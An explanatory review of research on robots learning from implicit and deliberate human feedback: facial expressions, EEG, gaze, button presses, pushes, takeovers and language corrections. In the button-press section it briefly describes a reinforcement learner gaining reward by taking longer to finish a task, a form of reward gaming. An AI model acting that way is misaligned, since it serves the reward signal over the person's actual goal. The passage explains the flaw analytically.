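Two of the researchers also marked every smile, pout, nod, head shake, eye-roll, frown and raised eyebrow in the videos. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically after about 1.5 seconds. Smiles were common but had no strong connection with either kind of event, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Single gestures also didn't show whether the taxi had lost $1 or $5.

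#### From a face to a reward

EMPATHIC uses existing software, OpenFace, to measure head position and facial muscle movements in each video frame. A neural network takes a short series of these measurements and estimates the probability that the person is reacting to each of the three rewards. The network receives no information about the game, so it can be used with other tasks.

The taxi isn't given the value of each object, so it assigns a probability to each of the six ways of matching the three rewards to the three objects. Suppose it hits a blue object, and the network gives the watcher's face a 50% probability of being a reaction to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. If all six assignments were equally likely before, the probability that blue objects are worth +6 rises from 33% to 50%. If the taxi hits another blue object and the network gives the same probabilities, it rises to 66%. The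 taxi then drives according to the most likely assignment.

The network ranked the objects significantly better than guessing on recordings from the same 17 people that it had not trained on. The researchers then tested whether a taxi could learn from live reactions. In 9 of 10 sessions with new people, it earned more than a taxi that acted at random. In 7 of the 10, the assignment it finally rated most likely was one that leads to the best driving. Its estimated probability that passengers were the most valuable objects approached 1 in only three sessions.

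Cui and colleagues call this test preliminary. They ran it during the COVID-19 pandemic with friends in their own homes. Unlike the original participants, the friends weren't paid and hadn't tried driving the taxi first. The researchers suspect both differences made the results worse. But friends may also have watched more attentively than strangers would.

#### Sorting cans

Finally, the network was tested on reactions to a different task. Fourteen of the original participants had also watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. They earned $2 when it binned a can and lost $1 when it binned something else. For each attempt, the researchers averaged the network's estimates of how positive each person's face looked throughout, then averaged across people.

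Ranking the eight different attempts by this average gave an order close to the true one, with a τ of 0.70. A τ this high would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.034). The three highest-ranked attempts all involved a can, but another attempt with a can ranked below those with a red bottle and a brown box.

This result is encouraging, but the arm followed fixed movements and didn't learn. The ranking also pooled many people's reactions, whereas a robot at home might have only one person to watch. The live test used new people but kept the original task, and the can test introduced a new task with the original people. Neither tested whether a robot could interpret a new person's reactions to a new task, as a household robot would need to do.

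EMPATHIC also depends on knowing when something has happened. The researchers trained the network only on moments when the taxi had gained or lost money. When they tried to predict the value of each ordinary move from faces, the network memorised its training data and did no better than a constant guess on new data. Two neighbouring moves could have different values while the face hardly changed. Averaging over a whole attempt, as in the can test, avoids this problem but doesn't show which part of the attempt was wrong.

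### Brain signals as rewards

Error-related potentials can occur when a person sees a robot make a mistake, even if their face doesn't move. To use them, researchers train a *decoder*, a program that takes a short stretch of EEG and estimates the probability p that it contains such a response. The simplest way to turn this into a reward is

reward = 1 − p

If the decoder outputs a 90% probability that the person noticed an error, the robot's reward is 0.1. At 20%, the reward is 0.8.

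Kim, Shin and Lee used this formula in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They trained their decoder on recordings from an earlier study, in which 12 people watched a robot make mistakes. They always tested it on a person whose recordings were left out of training, so a new user would not necessarily need a calibration session. For most people, it classified 70–90% of the recordings correctly.

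A simulated robot arm then had to pick up a can and move it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. It learned by trial and error under three reward schemes. With *sparse* rewards, it was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for hitting obstacles. *Dense* rewards added a researcher-designed score for staying close to an ideal path. The EEG scheme added the decoder's reward to the rewards for task events. The table gives the results for the last third of training.

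| Rewards | Success rate | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Deviation from ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Task events and EEG | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The arm never succeeded with sparse rewards alone, so the extra reward helped. Results varied widely between runs, and the EEG version's standard deviation of 0.39 was as large as its average success rate. In a separate comparison of three weights for the EEG reward, the arm learned fastest with the highest weight.

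While the arm was learning, Kim, Shin and Lee replayed EEG recordings from the earlier study instead of recording anyone live. The people in those recordings had never seen this arm, so their brain activity couldn't reflect how close they thought a gripper should come to a cereal box. For the replay to be informative, the simulation had to classify the arm's moves as good or bad and match the bad ones to recordings of errors. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a real EEG decoder's, but not whether people's brains respond to the things they would want a robot to change.

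Kim, Shin and Lee attribute the arm's inefficient paths to the aim of following the user's implicit preferences instead of the shortest route. No user had expressed any preferences about these routes, so noise in the reward is at least as plausible an explanation.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports similar results for an arm with seven joints that had to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster with decoded brain signals than with sparse rewards alone. Its success depended on the weight given to the brain signals. The improvement was consistent across people when the researchers used the best-performing weight, which someone setting up a robot for a new task wouldn't know in advance.

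With live users, the formula would also count inattention as approval, because p stays low and the reward close to 1 whenever the person isn't watching. A system could avoid this by tracking the person's gaze and ignoring the EEG when they look away.

### Where people look

A person's glance at a cup suggests that the cup matters for the next step, but it doesn't reveal whether the robot is doing well. Researchers can therefore use gaze to help a robot learn more from demonstrations, instead of turning it into a reward.

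For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people steering a two-armed robot through 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker or putting a pill in its case. The operators watched the robot's camera feed on a screen while an eye tracker measured their gaze position on the image 300 times a second. This produced 12,000 demonstrations with gaze data.

The researchers used these to train a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a model divides each image into patches and gives each patch a share of its attention. Training normally only penalises the model for failing to copy the operator's actions. Pani and colleagues added a second penalty:

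total penalty = error in copying the actions + λ × mismatch between gaze and attention

λ sets how much the gaze matters. The mismatch between the operator's gaze and the model's attention is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the operator looks at only one patch, the mismatch is ln 4, or 1.39, when the model gives that patch a quarter of its attention, 0.69 when it gives half, and zero when it gives all of it. The robot uses gaze only in training, so nobody needs an eye tracker afterwards.

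On 18 tasks with a physical robot, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Every task improved, but by very different amounts. Success at putting a cup on a plate rose from 39% to 64%, but success at hammering a nail rose only from 62% to 65%. Half of the 100 attempts at each task involved changes such as moved objects or unfamiliar clutter, and the average improvement on these was about as large as in the standard setting. This evidence is stronger than that from most studies of implicit signals because it comes from 1,800 attempts per method by a real robot.

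In further tests on six of the tasks, average success depended on the value of λ. It rose from 59.5% to 73.5% with λ = 0.001, but was 58.0% with λ = 0.01 and fell to 38.0% with λ = 10. People also look at things that don't matter for the task, so a model that follows their gaze too closely has less freedom to learn what does matter.

Pani and colleagues also replaced the operators' gaze with other targets. Success dropped to 55.5% when they made the model favour the middle of the image, and rose to 67.2% when they used a program that predicts where people are likely to look. The predicted gaze provided a little over half of the benefit of real gaze without an eye tracker.

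Training with gaze data doesn't always improve a robot's policy. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared gaze recorded with different demonstration devices. Policies trained with gaze from natural demonstrations outperformed a policy without gaze, particularly in unfamiliar conditions. Policies trained with gaze from other devices sometimes did worse than the policy without gaze. The worst gaze data came from a leader-follower system, in which the operator moves one arm and a second arm copies it.

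The paper suggests that the device changes what people look at. Someone struggling to control a gripper watches the gripper, but the sensors in the robot's joints already give the gripper's position. The robot would learn more if the person looked at the goal. GazeAct's operators also controlled their robot remotely, but their gaze still helped, possibly because Pani and colleagues gave gaze so little weight that the model could ignore unhelpful glances.

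### Detecting that something went wrong

A robot could also use people's reactions to detect that it has made a mistake, and then stop or ask for help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (*Why the face?*, 2025) tried to pick up such reactions with two small infrared cameras on a neckband, which film the wearer's chin and cheeks from below. The neckband stays with a person who moves around, unlike a camera on a desk.

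Thirty people watched 10 videos of robots failing, 10 of people failing and 10 in which nothing went wrong. The researchers analysed data from 25 participants, excluding the others for reasons such as poorly adjusted cameras and large earrings that shook in front of the lens. They then used a neural network to classify, moment by moment, whether the person was reacting to a failure.

The network was right 65.8% of the time for people who were not in its training data, compared with 60.6% for a model using OpenFace measurements from an ordinary webcam. But a program that always answered "no failure" would be right about 58% of the time, because that share of the data came from videos without failures.

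Training the network on 5% of a person's data raised its accuracy on the rest of that person's data to 84.7%. This suggests that people react differently from one another but each person is fairly consistent. The figure probably overstates how well the network would do in practice, because the researchers picked the 5% at random from the same recordings they used for testing. Some training and test samples may therefore have come from the same reaction, a fraction of a second apart. A fairer test would use different videos for training and testing.

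Parreira and colleagues measured only detection, and no robot learned from the results. The network also didn't distinguish between robot and human failures, so a robot that stopped whenever its owner reacted to a failure would also stop when the owner dropped a plate.

### Predicting which helper people prefer

Participants in these experiments had little to do except watch, whereas Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, studied people who were busy with their own task. They analysed webcam recordings of 194 people playing Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner. In one game, the partner helped early, while it still had enemies on its own side of the screen. In the other, it helped late, after finishing its own side. Afterwards, 116 players preferred the partner that helped late, 50 preferred the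 one that helped early, and 28 had no preference.

The researchers trained several standard programs to predict these answers and measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score here gives all three answers equal weight, so a program that always predicts the most popular one, the late partner, scores only 0.25.

The best program scored 0.50 using only the players' answers to survey questions about each game, such as whether they had liked the partner's behaviour. Adding facial movements, gaze and head position raised this to 0.56. Adding information about the game, such as scores and lives left, raised it to 0.60. The nonverbal signals improved three of the four types of program and made the fourth slightly worse.

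These gains are modest and may be partly luck. The researchers tried many ways of summarising the nonverbal signals and reported the best score for each type of program, and trying more versions is likely to raise the best score by chance. Every version with nonverbal signals also included the survey answers, so the study didn't test how well a program could predict preferences from faces alone. Survey answers remained the most important information, and the study supports using faces as a supplement to questions.

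### Asking people to label their own reactions

EMPATHIC could learn what facial expressions meant because its researchers had assigned a value to every event. In most real interactions, only the person reacting knows these values. Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore asked people to label their own interactions.

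A small robot photographed forty people. Before each photo, it performed four actions. Some were useful, such as centring the person's face, and others were not, such as turning its head away. Participants then watched a video of the session and rated every action from 1 to 7 for how competent, socially appropriate and entertaining it was.

People found it easier to remember what had happened if they rated the actions after each photo than if they waited until they had taken three. Stopping after each photo seemed to disrupt the session more, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. People who gave all three ratings for one action before moving on to the next labelled 12 actions in under five minutes on average, compared with about seven minutes for those who went through the whole session once for each quality.

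Zhang and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from people's faces, gaze and head movements. Its predictions for competence were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than the error from always predicting the average rating. For the other two qualities, it did not do significantly better than that baseline.

Even the result for competence doesn't prove that the faces helped, because the network also received the type of action the robot had taken, while the guess was the same for every action. A robot photographer that turns away from its subject will probably get a low rating whatever the subject's expression. To measure how much the faces added, the researchers would need to compare the network with one that receives only the type of action.

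### Late, missing and misdirected reactions

In EMPATHIC, reactions were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. People can react early because they see a crash coming. If a robot takes an action every second, a single frown could be a reaction to any of about six actions. EEG has more precise timing, but Kim, Shin and Lee still had to divide their recordings around moments when a robot had visibly done something right or wrong. There is no such moment when an arm moves smoothly and gradually gets too close to a vase.

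Hayes and colleagues had the same difficulty when 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. Some participants reacted late to the robot's mistakes, and others ignored them, so the researchers could not match reactions to single movements. Instead, they counted reactions over the whole sequence for one arm or leg. The table shows the average number of reactions per sequence.

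| Reaction | Robot danced correctly | Robot made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Smiles and nods were more common after mistakes, as were frowns and head shakes. Some participants seemed amused the first time the robot got a step wrong and less so when it happened again. Some nods came after a mistake, when the robot was getting the corrected steps right. The counts come from very few people, and some mistakes made the dance longer, which left more time for reactions of every kind. Still, the counts are a good reason not to give each expression a fixed meaning.

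Participants also differed greatly in how much they reacted. Three hardly reacted, even to mistakes they noticed, while one reacted more than twice as often as the average. Another frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot that it had danced correctly. Hayes and colleagues add that nodding and head-shaking differ between cultures. All their participants were native English speakers who had lived in the United States for years, so the study couldn't measure that difference.

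The remaining problem is that people also react to things other than the robot, as the Space Invaders player did when she lost her first life. Candon told AIhub that such reactions should be filtered out, which requires information about what else has just happened. This is consistent with the programs' improvement from 0.56 to 0.60 when they received information about the game.

This conflicts with one of EMPATHIC's main advantages. Its network receives no information about the task, so the researchers could use it for can sorting after training it only on reactions to the taxi game. But without that information, the network couldn't take into account that a spaceship had just exploded. A possible compromise is to keep the network that interprets faces independent of the task and add a second program that checks whether the robot could have caused the reaction. That program would have to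 be adapted to each new task, though perhaps with less data than a complete system would need.

### How accurate a decoder needs to be

A robot can learn from a decoder that is often wrong. Suppose the decoder gives a reward of 0 when it detects an error and 1 otherwise. If it is right 80% of the time, good actions receive 0.8 on average and bad actions 0.2. If it is right only 60% of the time, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Good actions still receive more, but the difference is smaller, so the robot needs more attempts to learn from it. This explains how Kim, Shin and Lee's arm could learn even with recordings that the decoder classified only slightly better than chance.

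The same decoder would be much less useful for deciding when the robot should stop. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are mistakes. A decoder that is right 80% of the time catches 40 of the mistakes but raises 190 false alarms. If the robot stopped at every alarm, more than four out of five stops would be unnecessary.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a decoder's errors are distributed across people. An average of 70% could mean that the decoder is right 70% of the time for everyone, in which case every robot can eventually learn, or that it is always right for seven people out of ten and always wrong for the other three, perhaps because they smile when they are annoyed. Robots trained by those three people would learn to do the opposite of what their trainers want, and more data would only reinforce the error. Reporting accuracy for each person, as Kim, Shin and Lee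 do, is therefore more informative than reporting only an average.

Learning from each person's own reactions could correct such reversals, and the large improvement in Parreira and colleagues' results suggests that a little personal data may help a lot. But the system needs labels for what those reactions meant. Parreira and colleagues could provide them because they had chosen the videos. In a kitchen, the owner would have to provide them, by rating recordings as Zhang and colleagues' participants did or by pressing a button when the robot gets something wrong. The robot would therefore need some deliberate teaching before it could learn from reactions that take the owner no effort.

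## Laboratory studies of people who teach on purpose

People who teach a robot on purpose often mean something different by their signals than the learning algorithm assumes. This mismatch can do more damage than misreading an implicit signal such as a frown, because designers usually give deliberate signals more weight.

### What a button press measures

Suppose a robot hands a cook the pepperoni, and the cook presses "good". In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole task, so its designers could count the press as one unit of reward. But if the cook presses "good" more often than "bad", the robot can gain reward by taking longer to finish. For example, if the cook presses a button at every step, and 70% of the presses are "good" (+1) and 30% are "bad" (−1), each step is worth 0.4 on average, and a robot that takes 50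 more steps to make the pizza gains an average of 20 points.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid this problem with a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They argue that people already consider an action's later consequences when they judge it, so the robot doesn't need to add up future presses. Instead, it learns to predict how the person would judge each action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. In the simplest case, each press changes the prediction like this:

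new prediction = old prediction + step size × (person's feedback − old prediction)

Suppose the robot predicts approval of 0.2 for fetching the cheese and 0 for fetching the pepperoni. It fetches the cheese, and the cook presses "bad". With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for cheese falls from 0.2 to 0.08. A second "bad" lowers it to −0.03, so the robot tries the pepperoni next. Criticism therefore makes the robot explore, and Knox and Stone found that they did not need to add random actions on the tasks they tried.

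If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied with the robot. Timing is harder to handle because people can judge actions one by one when they are several seconds apart, but not when the robot takes several actions per second. In tests on two tasks, people with no special expertise trained TAMER agents to perform well in fewer attempts than agents needed when they learned alone.

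Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as the robot improves, though they hadn't tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues made a similar idea central to COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). As Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues explain in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, COACH treats feedback as a comparison with the robot's current behaviour:

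feedback = value of the action − average value of the actions the robot's current policy would take

Suppose the right ingredient has a value of 1 and any other has a value of 0. If the robot chooses correctly 20% of the time, its average is 0.2, so a right choice earns +0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. Once it chooses correctly 90% of the time, a right choice earns only +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, because the cook now expects good choices and praises them only slightly. Jeon and colleagues' model of the good/bad button is similar in that people compare the robot with what they expected of it.

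TAMER and COACH differ most when someone praises a partly correct action. For example, a cook who wants pepperoni may praise a robot for fetching salami instead of its usual mushrooms, because salami is closer. TAMER will then predict high approval for salami until the cook has criticised that choice often enough. COACH makes the robot more likely to fetch salami for now, but treats the praise as evidence only that salami was better than the robot's usual choice.

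Hsiung and colleagues showed what can happen when teacher and robot interpret feedback differently. Their simulated teachers guided an agent across a grid with forbidden rooms, and the agent took each signal as a judgement of its latest action. When teachers instead judged the long-term value of the agent's current behaviour, the agents either reached the goal but entered forbidden rooms, or avoided them but hardly ever reached the goal. Teachers who judged only the latest action could train far-sighted agents to reach the goal without entering the rooms. Because the teachers were programs, the experiment shows how much a mismatch can harm learning but not which kind of feedback people give.

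### Rewards for what the robot should do next

TAMER and COACH both assume that feedback concerns something the robot has already done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that people often violate this assumption. The researchers asked 18 people to train Sophie, an animated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. They were told that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions.

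Many participants tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as hints to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

Sophie's software credited every reward to the latest action. If Sophie had just put down the spoon and someone rewarded the bowl to suggest using it next, the software recorded that putting down the spoon was good. TAMER and COACH would make the same mistake.

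However, the participants could give instructions only through rewards, and they might have used rewards differently if they had had another way to instruct. Hsiung and colleagues cite early studies in which most people who could both instruct and evaluate an agent chose to do both. A separate button for "do this next" might therefore prevent much of the confusion.

On average, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped criticizing because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Generous praise is less of a problem for TAMER than for a robot that adds up rewards, because only the ranking of actions matters. But a TAMER robot may keep repeating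 the first action that earns praise and never try a better one.

People differ in when they stay silent as much as in when they praise. The largest group of dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' experiments usually praised right actions and stayed silent after wrong ones. Suppose such a trainer praises 80% of right actions and criticises 10% of wrong ones. They stay silent after 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, so silence is 4.5 times as likely after a wrong action. If a trainer instead criticises 80% of wrong actions and praises 10% of right ones, silence is 4.5 times as likely after a right action. TAMER ignores silence, which is safe but loses this information. Loftin and colleagues instead estimate each trainer's habit along with the task.

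### Getting a busy person to press the button

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as training went on. Participants said they gave more once they realised it was helping. But Sophie's trainers had nothing else to do, and the researchers paid them according to how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone.

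People who are busy with their own task give less feedback, as in the Space Invaders study with a robot teammate that Candon described to AIhub. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report that the 71 players pressed the keys for praise and criticism a median of about four times per minute. The mean was eight, because a few players pressed far more often than the rest. Players kept giving feedback, with no clear decline over the six games of about a minute and a half each. The researchers had told players that the robot wouldn't adapt during the session, so they never had the encouragement of seeing it improve.

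As with Sophie, most of the feedback was positive (83.5%). When asked why they had pressed the keys, 30% of players gave "randomly" as one of their reasons, and four said they had praised the robot for playing better than they did. COACH's formula accounts for neither reason.

To test whether a spoken reminder would help, the researchers had the robot ask for feedback in the third and fourth games, either "so I am a better player" or "so we are a better team". The wording didn't affect how much feedback people gave, but players who heard "we" rated their own feedback as more helpful (5.7 against 4.9 out of 7) and found the robot less annoying (1.8 against 2.4).

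The timing of the reminder mattered more. Some players heard it just before the robot first crossed the screen to help them, and others heard it afterwards. In the ten seconds after the earlier reminder, players who had heard it pressed the keys at a rate of 22 times per minute, compared with 7 for those who hadn't heard one yet. The effect didn't last until the robot's later visits, and people responded less to the reminder in the fourth game than in the third. The two groups had also pressed at different rates before any reminder. Candon and colleagues corrected for this with four measures that they chose after noticing the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They measured only how much feedback people gave, not how useful it was. Even so, it probably makes sense for a robot to ask for feedback just before it tries something new.

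### Learning from a push

A push on the arm takes more effort than pressing a button, but it shows the robot a direction as well as a judgement. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, developed a simple way to learn from a push while the robot is still moving. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, then compares the features of the two paths:

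new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

Suppose a robot carrying coffee evaluates its path by two features, total height above the table and total distance from a laptop. The planned path has a height of 6 and a distance of 5. The owner pushes the arm down, bending the path to a height of 4 and a distance of 5.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for height falls by 0.2 and the weight for distance rises by 0.05. The robot replans with the new weights, so it keeps the cup low after the owner lets go.

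The owner may not have intended the change in distance, because it is hard to push an arm straight down. In later work, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot change only one weight per push to reduce this kind of accidental learning.

The update follows from the exponential choice formula, with an added penalty for physical effort. It assumes that people push only when the improvement is worth the effort, and that they apply the same standard to whoever or whatever they are correcting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested such assumptions with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm at any time. Without help, a competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and a weak one in 25%. Participants believed the robot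 was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. They found the opposite.

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of the path left when people stepped in (direct motion) | 4.6% | 14.2% |

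One possible explanation is that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with a weak one. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, even though the weak robot needed three times as many corrections, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

These results fit COACH's assumption that people judge a robot against its usual behaviour. They are harder to reconcile with Expert Intervention Learning, which uses one fixed threshold for what is good enough and keeps the data from every round. If a supervisor becomes stricter as the robot improves, the same action may count as good enough in an early round and bad in a later one. This is only an inference, because each participant saw a robot whose performance did not change.

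The miss rates also affect how much a robot can infer from silence. They imply that about 26% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. A robot should therefore be most careful about treating silence as approval early in training, when it makes many mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the opposite advice, based on reported failure rates of 4.1% and 7.1% among uncorrected attempts, but those figures are inconsistent with the miss rates they report.

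The study also tested whether it helps people to know early where the robot is going. *Legible* motion exaggerates the path towards the goal, while *predictable* motion takes the direct route. Legible motion didn't make people significantly better at judging when to step in, but with only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to place the shape more precisely. Wang and colleagues see this as support for the assumption that people trade off effort and precision. The support is limited, because the correlation was weak in every condition and doesn't show that anyone was weighing the two.

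### When supervisors take over

A person who takes over from a robot has to decide when to do so and then steer well. MILE assumes that people decide by comparing the robot's expected next action with their own, and HG-DAgger copies whatever they do next. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. The participants supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and could take control with a three-dimensional mouse.

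To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well. They used its value estimates, which are higher the sooner success is likely to follow, as a yardstick. They then measured progress over the last k steps:

progress = value of the current state − value of the state k steps ago

For all eight participants, the robot's progress tended to stall or reverse before they took over, though its individual actions were hardly worse just before takeovers than at other times. This suggests that supervisors watch for a while and then lose patience, which a model based on a single moment can't represent.

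Stalled progress explains only part of people's decisions to take over. The researchers used a rule based on stalled progress to predict takeovers in data they had set aside, and compared it with a rule that looked for bad individual actions. The progress rule identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, and the other rule identified 45%. But people had taken over at only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule picked out, compared with 11.4% for the other rule and 8.4% for random guessing. The study's protocol also refers to stepping in when the robot makes "insufficient progress", so participants may partly have been following instructions.

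People steered the robot less well than HG-DAgger assumes. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. The average action during a takeover left the robot 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

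These figures may underrate the teachers. They compare people with a policy that has its own way of doing the task, so they may undervalue a person who grasps an object from the left when the policy would grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found differences of this kind between people's corrections and the policies the robots eventually learned. Copying such corrections would still cause trouble, because a robot that mixes two good strategies may carry out neither properly.

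Their own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. The robot learns by trial and error from a reward for finishing the task, with a small bonus for actions the person took during a takeover. An ordinary learning algorithm would spread this bonus back to the actions that came before. A robot that had jammed a peg would then learn that jamming pegs is valuable, because a takeover and its bonus usually follow. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

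value used to choose actions = task reward + bonus + expected future value without bonuses

The bonus therefore makes the person's action more attractive but not the mistake that led to it. As the robot improves, people take over less often, so the bonus has less and less effect.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rate. HG-DAgger learned something useful but succeeded less often. In tests with simulated supervisors, HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections were perfect but fell behind as the corrections got worse. This supports the explanation that it relies too heavily on people steering well.

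The researchers also built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It ranked the six methods in the same order as the human supervisors did, while a simulated supervisor that reacts to individual bad actions did not. A model that predicts single takeovers poorly may therefore still be useful for comparing learning methods, although this ranking is based on only four people and two tasks.

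### Telling people what to compare

People answering a question about two trajectories have to pay attention, even though they don't have to steer the robot. The usual choice formula assumes that they consider everything they care about when they answer. In a coffee-carrying task from *Asking Smarter Questions*, they would have to check whether the cup stays upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and a person.

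The method starts with a person's demonstrations and sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they left unclear, and those that don't matter. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the unclear ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then chooses questions by information gain. Because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the unclear features, most of the questions are about them. The robot also tells the person which feature is unclear and asks them to focus on it.

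This explanation changes what the robot can learn from an answer. Suppose route A keeps one unit further from the person than route B but passes one unit closer to the laptop, and the owner cares equally about both. With β = 1 and weights of 1, an owner who considers both distances will pick A half the time, so the robot learns little from a single answer. If the robot asks the owner to consider only the distance from the person, they should pick A 73% of the time, and the robot learns that this distance matters.

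Twelve people tested the method in a simulated kitchen, answering ten questions per task with and without each of the two changes, better-aimed questions and explanations. Each change made the learned reward function significantly more accurate, and using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload.

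Participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations, though. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves. The robot assumes that people ignore the other features, but people like these may not. When people do ignore them, their answers contain no information about how important the named feature is compared with the rest. In simulations with one unclear feature, explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance then declined as it asked more questions. The researchers suggest directing the person's attention to more features once the unclear one is settled, but they haven't tested when to do this.

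In the human study, the robot also received a correct list of unclear features. In simulation, where it had to work out the list from demonstrations, it still did 13% better on average than the standard method after five questions, but it sometimes discarded good information because it mistook a well-taught feature for an unclear one. The study therefore shows that people can give useful answers when a robot asks about the right features, but not that a robot can identify those features from a real person's demonstrations.

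### Corrections in words

A person can use a sentence to teach a robot about a feature missing from its list, which they cannot do with a push or a comparison. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, introduces FLEX, a method that uses a language model to turn typed corrections into changes to the feature list.

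Suppose someone tells the robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX goes through three steps:

1. *Add*: the language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop.
2. *Generalise*: it infers a broader purpose and widens the feature to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. *Mask*: it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

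The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. Separating these steps makes sense because a demonstration that avoids a laptop may also happen to avoid a bowl, and the robot can't tell which one mattered.

In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Separating the steps made the results more reliable than asking the same language model to rewrite the whole list at once, which scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

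Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm in three tasks, such as carrying a lit candle past flammable objects. The objects on the table changed over five rounds, so a feature that had worked earlier could prove too narrow. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences, but not significantly higher for ease of use. The researchers also combined these corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a physical arm, though nobody corrected that arm while it was learning. With this combined data, FLEX learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence.

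The tasks suited FLEX's reliance on common sense. The researchers chose preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the path they should aim for. If an owner worried about one old laptop but not the phone beside it, FLEX would learn too broad a rule. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a home robot most needs to learn from its owner.

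FLEX also assumes that a sentence shows which features matter but not how much they matter. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, so FLEX learns nothing from the sentence. A push away from the laptop would directly increase that feature's weight, so the two kinds of correction could complement each other.

### Which assumptions hold up

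The assumption that people's deliberate signals point in the right direction more often than not holds, but only barely for takeovers. Several methods assume only that a correction is better than what the robot was doing. For single actions in the Q-OIL study, even this weak assumption was wrong 30–48% of the time. One correction from the most reliable supervisor would justify odds of 2.3 to 1 that the person's action was better, compared with only 1.07 to 1 for the least reliable. A robot that uses the same β for both will learn too little from the more reliable supervisor or far too much from the less reliable one.

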